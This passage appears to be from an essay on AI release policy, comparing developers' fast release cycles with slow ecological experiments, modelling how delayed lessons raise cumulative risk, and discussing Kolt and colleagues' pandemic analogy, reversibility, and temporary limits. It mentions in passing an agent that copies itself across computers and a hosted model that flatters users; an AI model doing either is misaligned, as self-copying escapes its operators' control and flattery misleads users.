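Developers get many more chances to learn than ecologists do. Gregory and colleagues' river experiment would take 12 to 16 years. In that time, a company releasing a model every three months would release 48 to 64. It could also fix a hosted model for every user at once, whereas a change in river flow may take years to affect the number of adult fish.

The same speed causes trouble when harm appears slowly. If a model makes some users worse at their jobs over two years, the company will have released eight successors, all of which may have the same fault, before it can measure the effect.

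Such a delay raises the total in the risk model. In the safer column, the total levels off at 6 per cent without a delay. If lessons arrive four releases late, so that the sixth release is the first to benefit from experience with the first, it levels off at about 17 per cent. If they arrive eight releases late, it levels off at about 36 per cent. The developer learns just as much from each release in every case, but releases more models before it can use the lessons.

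A developer could reduce this problem by releasing models less often, or by making smaller changes until the slow results arrive. It could also wait longer for some risks than for others. Testing whether a model invents facts may take only days, so it need not delay a release for long. A new ability to act without supervision might justify a longer wait before the next large increase in ability.

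Kolt and colleagues argue that acting early on limited information can do more good than acting later on better information, and they compare AI with a pandemic. Suppose 100 people are infected and the number doubles every three days. After two weeks, about 2,500 people will be infected. Officials will know more about the disease by then, but closing the borders may no longer contain it.

The comparison fits some AI risks better than others. A leaked model or an agent that copies itself could spread from computer to computer, and a late response might achieve very little. Flattery in a hosted model does not spread this way, and the company can still remove it after a month. For faults like this, it may be worth waiting for better evidence.

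Kolt and colleagues also recommend adaptive management, which is compatible with acting before the evidence is in if the early action is easier to reverse than the harm it prevents. A company that delays publishing a model's weights can still release them later, but it can't recall them once they are published. OpenAI's nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model probably prevented little harm, but the company could still publish the model afterwards.

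Early restrictions also have drawbacks, and people who benefit from them may try to make them permanent. A temporary limit on a new kind of model would be easier to justify if officials set a review date and said what they would measure in the meantime and which results would lead them to lift the limit.
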